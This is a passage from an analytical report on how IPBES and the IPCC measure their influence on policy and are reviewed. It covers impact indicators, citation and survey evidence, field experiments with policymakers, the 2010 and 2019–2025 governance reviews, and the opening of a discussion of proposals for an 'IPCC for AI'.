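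### What would turn a list into evidence

Suppose 30 countries report to TRACK that they revised their national plans for pollinators because of the IPBES pollinator assessment. To infer an effect, an evaluator would first need to know how many countries could have used the assessment in this way. If 35 countries revised such plans, most of them used the assessment, but if 140 did, most may not have. An evaluator cannot use TRACK to distinguish these cases, because governments do not submit entries about assessments they read but did not use.

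Trends are also hard to interpret without a denominator. In 2024 IPBES encouraged people to add examples to TRACK, at an online event and in a survey. The total can therefore rise because more people report examples, even if use stays the same.

The evaluator would then have to check the 30 claims against drafts and interviews. Perhaps 20 would hold up.

Twenty confirmed cases would still not show how many countries would have made the same changes anyway. That requires a comparison, but countries without an assessment are hard to find because IPBES publishes each one for all countries at once. Evaluators could instead compare pollinators with subjects IPBES has not begun to assess, such as pollution or poverty. If national plans changed as much on these subjects as on pollinators over the same years, the pollinator assessment probably added little. The comparison would be imperfect because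 IPBES tends to choose subjects on which governments already want to act, and policy on those might change faster even without a report.

### IPBES's indicators

IPBES also regularly reports indicators to its members. Stott and colleagues classified the 45 that cover its work on building capacity, strengthening knowledge and supporting policy.

| What the indicator measures | Number | Share | Example |
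|---|---|---|---|
| Resources invested | 0 | 0% | – |
| Activities | 9 | 20% | Training sessions for authors on the policy landscape |
| Outputs | 25 | 56% | Views and downloads of fact sheets |
| Outcomes | 10 | 22% | New national and regional science-policy platforms |
| Impact | 1 | 2% | Mentions of IPBES assessments in documents of environmental treaties |

The reviewers say nearly 80% of the indicators count activities or outputs, though their figures give 76%. About 20% are outcome-oriented, and one indicator "could be broadly interpreted as impact-oriented".

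Even this classification is generous, because a mention in a treaty document is at most evidence of use, not impact. Two of the ten outcome indicators measure how IPBES's own reports treat Indigenous and local knowledge, two count scientific papers, and only two directly count use in policy. One of those last two, a main measure of IPBES's results, takes its figures from a survey and from TRACK, a list that IPBES says it did not design for monitoring.

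Activity and output counts let the plenary check that staff carried out the work it paid for. But most of the 45 indicators lack clear definitions or targets, and only three have a time frame. If workshop attendance rises from 40 to 60, members have no agreed basis for calling that a success.

In February 2026 the IPBES plenary approved indicators for the next two years, including some that are closer to policy. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin lists two in particular:

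- the proportion of surveyed policymakers and official contacts who say that IPBES products give them usable policy options that fit their circumstances;
- the number of new or revised policies, strategies and official decisions that explicitly refer to IPBES findings or apply them.

The number of policies that refer to an assessment is a better measure of its use than the number of downloads, but it gives a passing reference the same weight as a new ban, and it has no denominator. A proportion taken from a survey has one, but its value depends on who answers.

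IPBES will report on these indicators at its next plenary, in the second half of 2027. Members have also asked the bureau and expert panel to prepare a wider framework for that meeting, with measures of both performance and impact. Stott and colleagues had recommended building such a framework on a "logic model", which sets out how each activity should lead to a result. IPBES would then have to state in advance what it expects a workshop or fact sheet to change.

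### Citations in policy documents

Citation counts avoid one weakness of TRACK because researchers can search for references themselves instead of relying on others to report them. Many use Overton, a searchable index of policy documents from around the world. *Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) used Overton to check more than 18 million scientific publications from 2010 to 2019 and found that policy documents had cited 3.9% of them at least once. Review articles were cited relatively often. Citations took time to appear, so an early count will understate the use of a new report.

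*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026) treats references to research in policy documents as potentially direct evidence that the research is relevant to policymaking. The strength of that evidence depends on who cited the research and why.

Overton's definition of a policy document is broad. Its sources include the US National Bureau of Economic Research, which publishes economists' working papers, and the IPCC itself. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) analysed Overton data in which the IPCC cited 54,251 papers and the Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency cited 7,151. A paper can therefore count as "cited in policy" because IPCC authors discussed it, even if no government acted on it. Counting the IPCC's citations would be circular in a study of its own influence, so researchers would have to remove its documents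 first.

A citation may also be purely symbolic. *Quantifying the Relevance of Youth Research Cited in the US Policy Documents* (2025) describes Zardo and Collie's study of policies on compensation for transport injuries in Victoria, Australia. All the references supported the policies, but the policies made very little use of the research evidence.

Citation counts miss a good deal of influence, because statutes seldom cite sources and scientists also present findings to governments in person. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (2025) compared a list of scientists with particular influence on the policy documents of intergovernmental organisations with the 1,639 people who wrote 12 IPCC reports. Ninety-seven people were on both lists. When a policy document cites one of them, the IPCC report may have drawn attention to the work, or the scientist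 may already have been well known.

Negotiating texts need especially careful reading, because delegates often use them to acknowledge another body's work. At their sixteenth conference, parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) adopted a decision welcoming IPBES's plans for two fast-track assessments and a second global assessment. None of these reports existed yet, so the parties could not have used their findings. The decision would still count towards the only IPBES indicator that the reviewers classed as measuring impact.

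Court rulings can be more informative, since judges have to explain their reasoning. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order for the Netherlands to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, in a case brought by the campaign group Urgenda. The IPCC's fourth assessment had given a range of 25–40% for developed countries as a group. The assessment clearly contributed to the ruling, because the judges took the 25% in the order from the bottom of that range. The range came from a chapter and the technical summary, so it influenced the ruling without line-by-line approval.

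The ruling is weaker evidence of impact on the climate, because the pandemic also reduced Dutch emissions in 2020. An evaluator would have to separate the pandemic's effect from the effect of the measures the government took because of the ruling.

### Surveys of officials and other users

Surveys can record uses of an assessment that leave no citation. IPBES ran one in June and July 2024. According to its *Information on advanced work on policy instruments, policy support tools and methodologies* (2024), 91% of respondents said they had used IPBES assessments directly in their work, including everyone who answered on behalf of a government.

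Of the more than 17,000 people invited to take the IPBES survey, 79 replied. Twelve answered for governments, although IPBES has about 150 member states, and 59 answered as individual experts. Among respondents, 91% used the assessments. If nobody else who was invited had used them, the share among all invitees would be about 0.4%. The true share is probably well above 0.4%, but this survey does not narrow the range much, because people who use IPBES reports have more reason to answer questions about them.

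The most common reason for using the assessments, at 28%, was to revise or carry out environmental plans and policies. Another 16% used them for advocacy. One respondent described using the global assessment to design and run a Colombian programme called "Biodiverse and Resilient Cities". Some of the percentages are hard to reconcile. IPBES also reports that 3% had not used the assessments in their work, but the first figure implies about 9%.

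The answers about obstacles are more useful, because even a few knowledgeable people can identify a real problem. Respondents mentioned the volume and complexity of the reports, language barriers, a lack of local data and too few experts in national governments. IPBES can act on these obstacles without knowing exactly how common each one is.

A survey with many replies can still be unrepresentative. IPBES's *Information on strengthened engagement of stakeholders* (2021) reports a 2020 survey completed by 1,024 people, about 6% of those invited. IPBES deliberately left out member governments and their official contacts, and 57% of respondents worked mainly in universities, research or teaching, compared with 7% in policy. IPBES gave a margin of error of 1.9% at 99% confidence. The usual formula gives about 4% for a random sample of that size, but neither figure applies here because people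 chose whether to reply.

Low response rates will matter more now that IPBES has made policymakers' opinions an official indicator. If only 12 government representatives answer again, one changed answer would move the result for governments by about eight percentage points. IPBES could get a more reliable figure by choosing 60 countries at random and telephoning their officials until most had answered.

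### Tracing a finding into a decision

Tracing follows a particular finding through drafts, meetings and people until it reaches a decision or disappears. It takes much more work than counting citations but can show what an assessment contributed.

Stott and colleagues say that the 2019 IPBES global assessment informed the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, the set of targets governments adopted in December 2022. They attribute this influence to the assessment's account of the direct and indirect causes of biodiversity loss, but do not trace how that account reached the framework's text.

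Some evidence supports the claim. The framework mentions the assessment by name and repeats its estimate that around a million species face extinction. The framework's targets also address all five direct causes that the assessment identified: changes in land and sea use, overexploitation, climate change, pollution and invasive species.

The match between causes and targets is limited evidence of IPBES's influence, because negotiators could have produced a similar list without it. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment had named much the same five causes in 2005, and the previous global targets, from 2010, also dealt with them. A better test would be to find something that first appeared in the 2019 assessment, such as its ranking of the causes, and check whether negotiators changed a draft target after authors presented it to them. Without such a test, it is reasonable to credit the assessment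 with making the case for action more urgent, but not with deciding what the targets cover.

The temperature goal in the 2015 Paris Agreement has a documented history. In 2010 governments agreed to hold warming below 2°C and to review later whether the limit should be 1.5°C, as small island states wanted. Between 2013 and 2015, IPCC authors and other experts discussed the findings of the fifth assessment with negotiators in a series of meetings called the structured expert dialogue. The report of those meetings said that governments should treat 2°C as a "defence line" rather than a safe level of warming, and that the science on 1.5°C was less robust. In Paris, governments agreed to keep warming "well below" 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

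Dated documents show that IPCC findings reached negotiators before the decision, and the final wording is close to the dialogue's conclusion. This is good evidence that the IPCC contributed to the stronger wording on 2°C. Its role in the 1.5°C goal is harder to establish, because island states had demanded that limit for years and had built a large coalition behind it by the end of the summit. Governments requested the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C when they adopted the goal in Paris, and it came out in 2018.

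Researchers tend to trace famous successes. Anyone who works backwards from the Paris Agreement will find reports that came before it, but this doesn't show how often such reports influence policy. A fairer study would pick 20 findings on the day an assessment is published and follow all of them for ten years, including any that have no effect on policy.

### An experiment with climate negotiators

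Experiments can supply the missing comparison by randomly assigning who receives which information, but few researchers have managed to run them on policymakers.

For *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues (2017) interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the Paris summit. More than half were active negotiators, including eight heads of delegation. Each person first estimated the likelihood of four ranges of warming by 2100 if countries carried out their existing pledges. The median estimate for warming below 2°C, the goal governments were negotiating at the time, was 8%.

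The researchers then described a path for global emissions after 2030 and showed each person a chart of what 30 climate models from the IPCC's fifth assessment predicted for it. They chose at random between three versions of the chart. The simplest gave the average and the range containing 90% of the predictions. Another added dots for the models outside that range, and the most detailed had a dot for every model. Participants then estimated the probabilities again, this time for that emissions path.

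About 19% adopted the models' forecast almost exactly, 61% moved towards it, and 18% did not change their estimates. On average, people moved only about a fifth of the way from their first estimates to the forecast. Policymakers who saw a dot for every model moved closer to the forecast than those who saw the simplest chart, except in their estimates for warming above 4°C.

Bosetti and colleagues repeated the main parts of the experiment with European business students who had spent months preparing for a mock climate negotiation. The students started with similar beliefs but ended closer to the forecast, and the type of chart made no significant difference to them. If the IPCC had tested its charts only on students, it would have missed the advantage of showing every model.

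It is less certain that the policymakers were ignoring science. They reported more confidence in their first estimates than the students did, which may have made them harder to persuade. Negotiators may also have been reluctant to depart from their country's position. Some may have allowed for the chance that emissions would differ from the path they were given, in which case they were answering a different question, not rejecting the models.

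Participants were randomly assigned a chart, but all of them saw a forecast, so the experiment shows which chart worked better and not how much difference a forecast makes compared with none. The experiment also ended with the second set of estimates, and nobody observed whether participants negotiated differently afterward. It therefore supports only a narrow recommendation, that assessment bodies should test important charts on negotiators before publishing them.

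### Experiments with Brazilian mayors

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) went further in *How Research Affects Policy* by measuring what governments did. They worked with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities, a non-partisan association that trains and represents local governments.

One of two experiments by Hjort and colleagues tested whether officials wanted research and learned from it. The 764 participants, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their municipality. They could then use lottery tickets for a trip to the United States to buy the result of a real study, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. Those who learned a result moved their estimates roughly 30% of the way towards it on average, although about a quarter of participants did not change theirs. They gave more weight to large studies than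 to small ones, but no more to studies from Jamaica or Colombia than to those from the United States. The researchers found no sign that participants favoured results that agreed with what they already believed.

The other experiment covered 1,818 municipalities whose mayors attended a convention in late 2016. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the mayors and invited them to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A local presenter explained the results of several rigorous studies, showed a sample letter and handed out a short brief. The other 937 were not invited. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether they were using such letters.

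Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32% were using them. Attending the session raised the probability by ten percentage points, or about a third. Only 38% of invited mayors attended, so the implied difference between the invited and uninvited groups is about four points.

This is much stronger evidence of an effect than a list or a survey can provide, because the researchers chose whom to invite at random, checked what municipalities did, and could calculate the share that adopted the policy. Still, the research findings may not have caused the effect. Some mayors may not have known about reminder letters, and a plain recommendation might have worked as well. The session did not increase the use of another tax policy, financial incentives for paying, which makes it less likely that it merely reminded mayors to think about tax.

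The result contradicts the idea that political leaders ignore evidence and follow only their interests. But Hjort and colleagues chose a policy that was cheap, easy to introduce and not obviously controversial, and it brings in money for mayors who adopt it. A government that acts on an IPCC report on coal may face closed mines and angry voters. It also usually has to persuade a parliament or several ministries, while Brazilian mayors have considerable power to act alone.

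Even when evidence is easy to act on, officials may also care about outcomes it doesn't measure. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa, 2025) examines charitable incentives to encourage physical activity in Japan. Policymakers choosing between hypothetical programmes valued increases in the number of steps people took, but they also valued other outcomes, so better evidence about steps would change only part of their reasoning.

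The Brazilian session resembled IPBES's policy support more than its assessments, because the mayors left with a tested measure and a template for using it. The study also compared receiving a summary of research with receiving none. An assessment body needs a different comparison to learn what its own process adds. Researchers could give some officials an approved IPBES summary and others the same findings under a university's name. If officials acted more often on the approved version, that would be direct evidence that governments' approval makes a finding more influential.

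Such a study would work better with individual officials or cities than with countries. If IPBES invited half of its 153 members to a workshop promoting a policy that a third of all members already had, chance alone would often produce a gap in adoption of seven or eight percentage points between the two halves. That would hide an effect as small as the one in Brazil. With a few thousand city councils, IPBES could detect an effect of that size, but it would still have to guess whether national governments respond in the same way.

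## How these bodies are reviewed

Governments usually learn from reviews whether an assessment body chooses its authors fairly, answers its critics and makes good use of its officers' time. Data on policy impact are not enough to judge this, so it matters who writes the review questions and who picks the reviewers.

### Four kinds of review

Peer review tests a draft report. In an internal review, a body's own officers or delegates examine its procedures. In an external review, people who do not run the body evaluate it, normally at the body's request. Outside scholarship is research the body did not commission.

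| Kind | Who sets the questions | Who picks the reviewers | Who decides what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | The body's procedures | Experts register themselves; governments choose their own | The report's authors |
| Internal review | The plenary | Nobody, since officers or delegates do the work | The plenary |
| External review | The plenary, or the officials who ask for it | The plenary, the bureau or an outside organisation | The plenary |
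| Outside scholarship | The researchers | Journals choose referees for the research | Nobody has to respond |

Peer review can miss serious mistakes even with many reviewers. Drafts of the IPCC's fourth assessment drew 90,000 comments, according to *Climate change assessments* (2010), a review by the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies. An error about Himalayan glaciers was still published. Lead authors, not review editors, have the final say on a chapter.

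People close to the work also seem less satisfied with peer review. In the survey by Stott and colleagues, 73% of all respondents rated IPBES's review of its drafts as effective, compared with 56% of authors and fellows closely involved in assessments. IPBES publishes the comments and replies after it completes a report, but they are hard to find on its website. Reviewers often do not learn what happened to their comments, and some raise the same points again in the next round or in the plenary.

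Scholars can ask questions that no plenary would approve, but they often need a body's permission to observe its work. In 2016 the IPCC adopted a procedure for deciding on researchers' requests to see information and attend meetings. Some of these scholars are insiders. For example, Stott and colleagues cite a 2025 article on the shortage of women in senior author roles by Pamela McElwee, who has co-chaired an IPBES assessment. Commissioned reviewers can bring research like this to governments that would not otherwise read it.

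The UN auditors who examined UNSCEAR's secretariat have also examined the IPBES secretariat. They answer to the UN rather than to the bodies they examine. In June 2025 they reported that the IPBES secretariat was carrying out the work programme effectively but might have too few staff for its workload. Such audits are useful for checking staffing and money, but they do not test whether an assessment helps a minister.

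### The 2010 review of the IPCC

The IPCC's 2007 report on climate impacts stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date with no sound evidence behind it. The mistake became a public scandal in early 2010, soon after someone released climate scientists' private emails, which critics read as evidence of manipulated data. The Dutch government's environmental assessment agency examined the impacts report and concluded that the report's key findings were still valid. Polls in the United States and the United Kingdom nonetheless showed falling public confidence in climate science.

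In March 2010 the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, asked the InterAcademy Council for an independent review. Pachauri had an interest in the result, but neither he nor Ban chose the reviewers. The council invited the world's science and engineering academies to nominate candidates, and its board appointed 12 of them under Harold Shapiro, an economist and former president of Princeton University.

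UNEP signed a $950,000 contract for the review of the IPCC, and WMO and seven governments also contributed. These funders all had a stake in the IPCC, but they had no say in the review committee's membership. Twelve other experts reviewed the committee's draft before publication.

The committee was appointed in May and published its report on 30 August. It met three times and heard from IPCC leaders and from critics such as the climatologist John Christy. More than 400 other people gave evidence in person or in writing. The committee examined how the IPCC worked, not whether its climate science was right, as PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) pointed out on 31 August. An article by the committee's vice-chair, Diab (2011), in *Climate change research*, also presents the review as mainly about governance, not the recent controversies.

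The committee judged the assessment process successful overall but found that its management had hardly changed in two decades, while the task and public scrutiny had grown. Important decisions came up more than once a year, yet the plenary met only annually and the Bureau had few powers to act between meetings.

It also found that the three working groups expressed uncertainty in different ways. The physical science group mostly gave the probability of an event, the impacts group mostly gave its confidence in a statement, and the mitigation group described the amount of evidence and agreement. The impacts group had sometimes claimed high confidence with little evidence, or for statements too vague to refute. For example, a claim that warming "could affect" farming in a region is almost certainly true but of very little use to a farm minister.

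### What the IPCC adopted

Members acted on some recommendations that October and set up four task groups to work on the rest. The table draws on the IPCC's (2026) chronology of rule changes.

| Recommendation | What the IPCC did |
|---|---|
| An executive committee to act between plenaries, with three independent members | Created the committee in 2011, but with only IPCC officers as full members |
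| An elected executive director, serving for one assessment | Kept a secretary at the head of the secretariat |
| Stronger review editors and more targeted replies to comments | Revised the report procedures in 2011; officers still worried about the volume of comments in 2026 |
| A common scale for evidence and agreement, with probabilities only where evidence is sufficient | Issued new guidance on uncertainty |
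| A communications strategy, with rules on who speaks for the IPCC | Adopted a strategy in 2012 |
| Clear criteria for choosing participants | Has criteria for authors, though officers wanted them clearer in 2026 |

The review also led to a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors. This procedure was perhaps the most direct response to the glacier affair, in which critics had attacked both the mistake and how slowly the IPCC responded to it.

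The IPCC's members were more willing to change how authors write reports than to share control with outsiders. The executive committee's independent members were meant to include people from outside climate science, to make it more credible. Without them, the IPCC could make decisions faster but did not gain the outside check. A director limited to one assessment would also have been replaced regularly, whereas the secretary, Abdalah Mokssit, had been in his post since 2016 and was about to retire in March 2026.

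The committee suggested that it might be desirable to publish the physical science report a year or two before the other main reports. Some current proposals to delay the impacts and mitigation reports until 2029 would create a similar gap, although the governments behind them give other reasons.

### The IPCC's review of its own rules

The IPCC's chronology suggests that the required five-yearly reviews of its principles have achieved little. The 2003 review led to editorial changes. In 2008 members concluded that no revision was necessary, although the report with the glacier error had come out the year before. Members began another review in 2020 but took it off the agenda in 2021 because they did not want to conduct it online during the pandemic.

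Public embarrassment has therefore changed the IPCC's rules far more than scheduled reviews have. Scheduled reviews may have less to do because members amend the detailed procedures whenever a problem arises, but this depends on somebody noticing the problem, and in 2008 nobody had acted on the glacier error.

Preparations for the review due in 2025 started with the officers. Members of the executive committee submitted topics, and in February 2026 the Bureau gave priority to 12 of them. Several concerned basic questions about who does what:

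- The chair, Jim Skea, reported "genuine confusion" over whether each working group's officers or the whole Bureau choose authors.
- Chapter scientists, who assist author teams, have no standing in the rules.
- The chair and vice-chairs have no formal terms of reference.
- Officers disagreed about whether candidates should declare conflicts of interest when nominated or only after selection. Early declarations could prevent a disruptive change to an author team, but opponents feared an extra barrier for nominees from developing countries.
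- Authors need guidance on using artificial intelligence. Many officers wanted the plenary to deal with this, but Skea advised waiting for the report of an expert meeting.

In Bangkok that March, 19 delegations added their own proposals, which the IPCC (2026) collected in a separate paper. Switzerland and Sweden would accept only small, "surgical" changes to the appendices. India wanted no limit on the topics, no deadline and no work between sessions at that stage. Russia wanted unconditional priority for government-nominated experts.

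Some proposals would have affected the dispute over the seventh assessment's dates. India asked for at least 12 weeks between review periods, which would have made it harder to finish the main reports in 2028. Saudi Arabia wanted a majority of developing countries to be present for every decision. The United Kingdom proposed voting on procedural matters when consensus failed, which could have weakened the veto of governments that opposed the 2028 dates. Members could not agree even on how to conduct the review, which is unsurprising given these stakes.

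Delegates also disagreed about whether the rules adequately cover sessions that fail to approve a summary. One Bureau member wanted a plan for such sessions. Saudi Arabia and India replied that there was nothing to fix, because there can be no approval without consensus, and India added that there would then be no report. UNEP, however, published its Global Environment Outlook in 2025 without an approved summary.

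The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that participants at first generally agreed the procedures were working well. Suggestions for small improvements then gave way to calls for a comprehensive review with no time limit. The Panel finally decided to consider the review "at future sessions, as appropriate", without setting a date or assigning anyone to prepare the next step (IPCC, *Decisions adopted by the Panel*, 2026).

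There was a reasonable case for delay, because the plenary has to start approving reports in 2027 and new rules could disrupt work already under way. But the decision to postpone could also have set a new date, after the last approval session. In announcing the postponement, the IPCC called the rules under review "critical" to its capacity to produce neutral and robust assessments.

### The 2019 review of IPBES

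IPBES planned its first review without being prompted by a scandal. Members approved the terms of reference, and the bureau and expert panel then reviewed their own work and passed the results to ten outside reviewers. The reviewers wrote that the plenary had approved them, but according to the covering note, the plenary only took note of their selection. IPBES chose a professional organisation by competitive bidding to coordinate the work.

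The IPBES reviewers used an online survey, interviews, focus groups and two studies of media coverage and publications, and produced 45 findings and 36 recommendations. They found that IPBES had built a strong scientific reputation in five years of active work and had managed its money well. But they also found that it tended to treat an assessment as the end of a process, with a "tacit expectation that knowledge will have influence just by 'being'".

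Policy support was the least successful of the platform's four functions and had consisted mainly of an online catalogue of tools. Summaries were often too general for governments to act on domestically. The reviewers wanted policy options to shape every stage of an assessment, and they wanted more officials and managers of natural areas to take part.

They also criticised the division of work between the bureau and the expert panel. IPBES had created two bodies partly to protect scientific independence, but participants saw duplicated effort and doubted that the arrangement protected independence. One recommendation was to separate the bodies' duties more clearly, but another was to adopt a simpler structure, on the grounds that having two bodies was cumbersome.

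The reviewers suggested asking governments for funding, either under a formula based on national income or through pledges. They asked members to treat all 36 recommendations as a set, at least initially. This kept members from choosing only the easy ones but gave a small secretariat little help in deciding where to start.

### The 2025 midterm review

The bureau had a larger part in choosing the reviewers for the second review. It drafted the terms of reference with the expert panel, and the plenary approved them. Members nominated candidates, and the bureau appointed 12 of them as unpaid reviewers. The review's subjects included the bureau's own performance and the secretariat, which helped revise the survey.

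Despite these links, Stott and colleagues criticised the bureau for having one woman among its ten members and recommended more training for bureau members. But an appointing body can influence a review without interfering in the text, by choosing reviewers who share its assumptions. The 2010 arrangement was safer because an outside organisation selected the reviewers.

The reviewers worked from March to October 2025. Of the 249 people who completed their survey, they excluded 54 whose answers suggested carelessness, such as giving the same reply to nearly every question. This left 195 valid responses and lowered the overall rate of agreement from 65% to 60%. Pacific island states were poorly represented, and English was the main language throughout.

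The reviewers also consulted more than 110 people in interviews and focus groups. A more detailed count in their annex gives 125:

| Group | Participants |
|---|---|
| Governments' official contacts | 42 |
| Bureau and expert panel | 26 |
| Task forces and technical support units | 25 |
| Non-governmental stakeholders | 12 |
| Secretariat | 6 |
| Assessment authors | 6 |
| Holders of Indigenous and local knowledge | 6 |
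| Current or former representatives of environmental treaties | 2 |

Nearly half of the people consulted for the review helped to run IPBES or deliver its work programme, even without counting the authors. They were well placed to explain why a task force was struggling, but less well placed to judge whether an agriculture ministry found a report useful. Only two people represented the treaties, which are among the platform's main users, and there was no separate group for officials who never read its reports. The review is therefore stronger evidence about how IPBES works than about what it achieves.

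The reviewers first sorted the transcripts into themes using ChatGPT, then compared the results with their own notes. Their findings included some new problems. Approval sessions were becoming more adversarial, and fast-track assessments left authors too little time to exchange ideas. Technical support units closed six months after governments approved a summary, just when officials might want help using it.

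The review ended with 35 recommendations, each with practical options. The reviewers picked out 11 as priorities, which gave members more guidance than the 2019 list:

- **How IPBES works:** better preparation for plenaries, a more capable and diverse expert panel, stronger support for governments' official contacts, closer work with partners, equitable participation, and more donors.
- **What it produces:** better scoping, a wider range of authors, greater policy relevance, stronger policy support, and a work programme that can adapt while making use of existing reports.

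A system for monitoring performance and impact was among the 35 but not the 11. This omission is surprising because, without better data, the next reviewers will again have to rely largely on opinions.

### Comparing the two IPBES reviews

| Subject | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific reputation | Strong | Strong |
| Policy support | Least successful function | Has its own support unit, but limited capacity and no task force |
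| National uptake | Summaries too general for governments to act on | Many countries lack staff to adapt findings; some good examples |
| Donors | Some members paid rarely or never | About 20 members pay regularly |
| Range of expertise | Too few social scientists | 24 of the 25 expert panel members came from the natural sciences |
| Indigenous and local knowledge | Important advances, but frustration and no working system for participation | A "major success", with uneven representation |
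| Bureau and expert panel | Duplicated work and unclear duties | Duties separated, but some confusion remained |
| Secretariat | Highly praised and overworked | Highly praised and overworked |
| Website | "Not fit for purpose" | Hard to navigate |
| Monitoring | No explicit account of how work should lead to impact | Indicators introduced, but mostly of activities and outputs |

IPBES made its clearest progress on Indigenous and local knowledge. In 2019 the reviewers wanted it to urgently review its task force on the subject. By 2025 its workshops for knowledge holders and authors had become one of its most admired activities. Both reviews found weaknesses in policy support, donations and national uptake. They described the policy support problem in similar words, although IPBES had done more about it between the reviews than the wording might suggest.

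### Why the same problems came back

IPBES has been selective about its reviewers' recommendations, repeatedly drawing the same complaints but also making changes after 2019. Stott and colleagues report that it carried out the recommendations on separating the duties of its two bodies, though it kept both. It also acted on Indigenous knowledge and commissioned another review.

Responsibility may instead lie with the member governments. If so, problems that officers and staff can solve should have improved more than those that need governments' money or people. The record mostly fits this pattern. IPBES grew from 131 members at the first review to 153 by February 2026, yet only about 20 were regular donors. Governments also decide how much time their official contacts have for IPBES, and regional groups put forward candidates for the expert panel. The website is an exception, because improving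 it does not require scientists or ministries in 150 countries to act.

Some of the difficulty may be inherent in global assessment. A single global report cannot explain what every country should do about its own wetlands, and voluntary funding lets a government benefit from reports that others pay for, as the IPCC's narrow donor base suggests. IPBES's independence also limits how far treaty bodies can shape a report to meet their needs, so some loss of relevance may be unavoidable.

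Limited national uptake of IPBES assessments is at least partly avoidable, because some countries have found ways around it. South Korea's National Institute of Ecology turns IPBES findings into projects for ministries, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo has set up a national platform. These examples suggest that each country needs its own people who can adapt a global report. IPBES can train such people but cannot employ them in every country.

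The review methods could also partly explain the repetition. Both panels built on internal reviews and consulted many people already involved in IPBES. Almost any official would like a global report to be more relevant to their own country, so this complaint would probably recur even if the reports had improved. Neither panel measured national uptake in a way that allows comparison over time.

Members' choices seem to best explain the narrow donor base and much of the limited uptake. Policy support is a more mixed case, because IPBES gave it staff but the plenary kept ordering assessments that competed with it for money and attention. A third review that repeats the same advice would add little unless it also specified which members had to act and what they should stop paying for.

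### What members did with the 2025 review

At their February 2026 plenary in Manchester, IPBES members welcomed the report and the responses from the bureau, expert panel and executive secretary. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they asked the bureau and expert panel to prepare a costed proposal for carrying out the recommendations. The next plenary, in the second half of 2027, will consider the proposal.

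Members also invited outside ideas. IPBES's *Call for Concrete Proposals for the Implementation of the Recommendations* gave governments, organisations and other interested people until 5 July 2026 to submit them. The proposal has to take account of what IPBES has the money and capacity to do.

Asking for costs was sensible because IPBES already spends more than it receives. The reviewers expected that six of their first ten recommendations would require more spending and that the other four probably would too, and they made clear that their list was not a funded plan. Once members have a costed proposal, they will have to choose between, for instance, more in-person meetings for the expert panel and more help for national officials.

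The delay is harder to justify for improvements that cost little. Members could ask authors for shorter summaries without waiting for a budget, as Latin American and Caribbean countries called for in Manchester. The plenary encouraged members to consider the recommendations in the meantime but did not require anyone to act on them.

Members will see the proposal about two years after the review and eight years after the previous one. The current work programme runs to 2030, and another review is due at its end. Stott and colleagues want the next reviewers to start early enough to observe a plenary and the whole period between two sessions. They might therefore begin in 2028 or 2029, when IPBES would have had little time to carry out whatever members approve in 2027.

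## When lessons carry over to emerging technologies

Reviews of the IPCC and IPBES offer much advice on designing a new panel, but some of it may not suit a technology that changes within months. A design lesson carries over if a feature worked in the old body, someone knows why it worked, and the reason also holds in the new setting.

The IPCC's trust fund pays for delegates and authors from developing countries to travel to meetings because many of them could not otherwise attend, and the same would be true of any global panel that meets in person. According to Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, the UN panel on AI meets mostly online. Flights therefore matter less to its members, and copying the IPCC's travel budget would spend money on the wrong obstacle. Members still need employers who will give them time for the work.

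UNSCEAR's freedom from government approval is harder to transfer. Governments send the committee data and comment on its drafts, but they do not approve its reports, and regulators use them anyway. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argue in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) that this works partly because radiation science is fairly stable. The committee also stays away from economic benefits and safety standards, and it has only 31 member countries. AI research is not stable, and governments care a great deal about its economic benefits, so UNSCEAR's record is weak evidence that an AI panel could win the same trust without government approval.

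Often nobody knows why a feature of an assessment body worked, or even whether it did. Supporters of line-by-line approval credit it with giving governments ownership of the findings, but no one has tested an approved summary against an unapproved one on the same science.

### The "IPCC for AI" argument

*We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023) proposed an International Panel on AI Safety two weeks before the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom. Mustafa Suleyman was running the AI company Inflection at the time, and Eric Schmidt had run Google. Eight days later, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out the panel's design principles. Two of the proposal's seven authors, Suleyman and Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, led companies whose products the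 panel would have assessed.

The argument behind this and similar proposals has three premises:

1. Governments agree more easily when they accept the same facts.
2. The IPCC gave them such facts about climate change.
3. A similar body would do the same for AI.

Pouget and colleagues call shared scientific understanding a necessary precondition for progress on climate, biodiversity and radiation, while accepting that it does not guarantee it. This first premise is plausible, but "necessary" may be too strong as a general rule. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, when scientists had assessed the threat to the ozone layer but had not yet settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica. Shared facts can also make agreement harder. If a report convinced two rival states that advanced AI would give one of them a lasting military advantage, both might speed up development.

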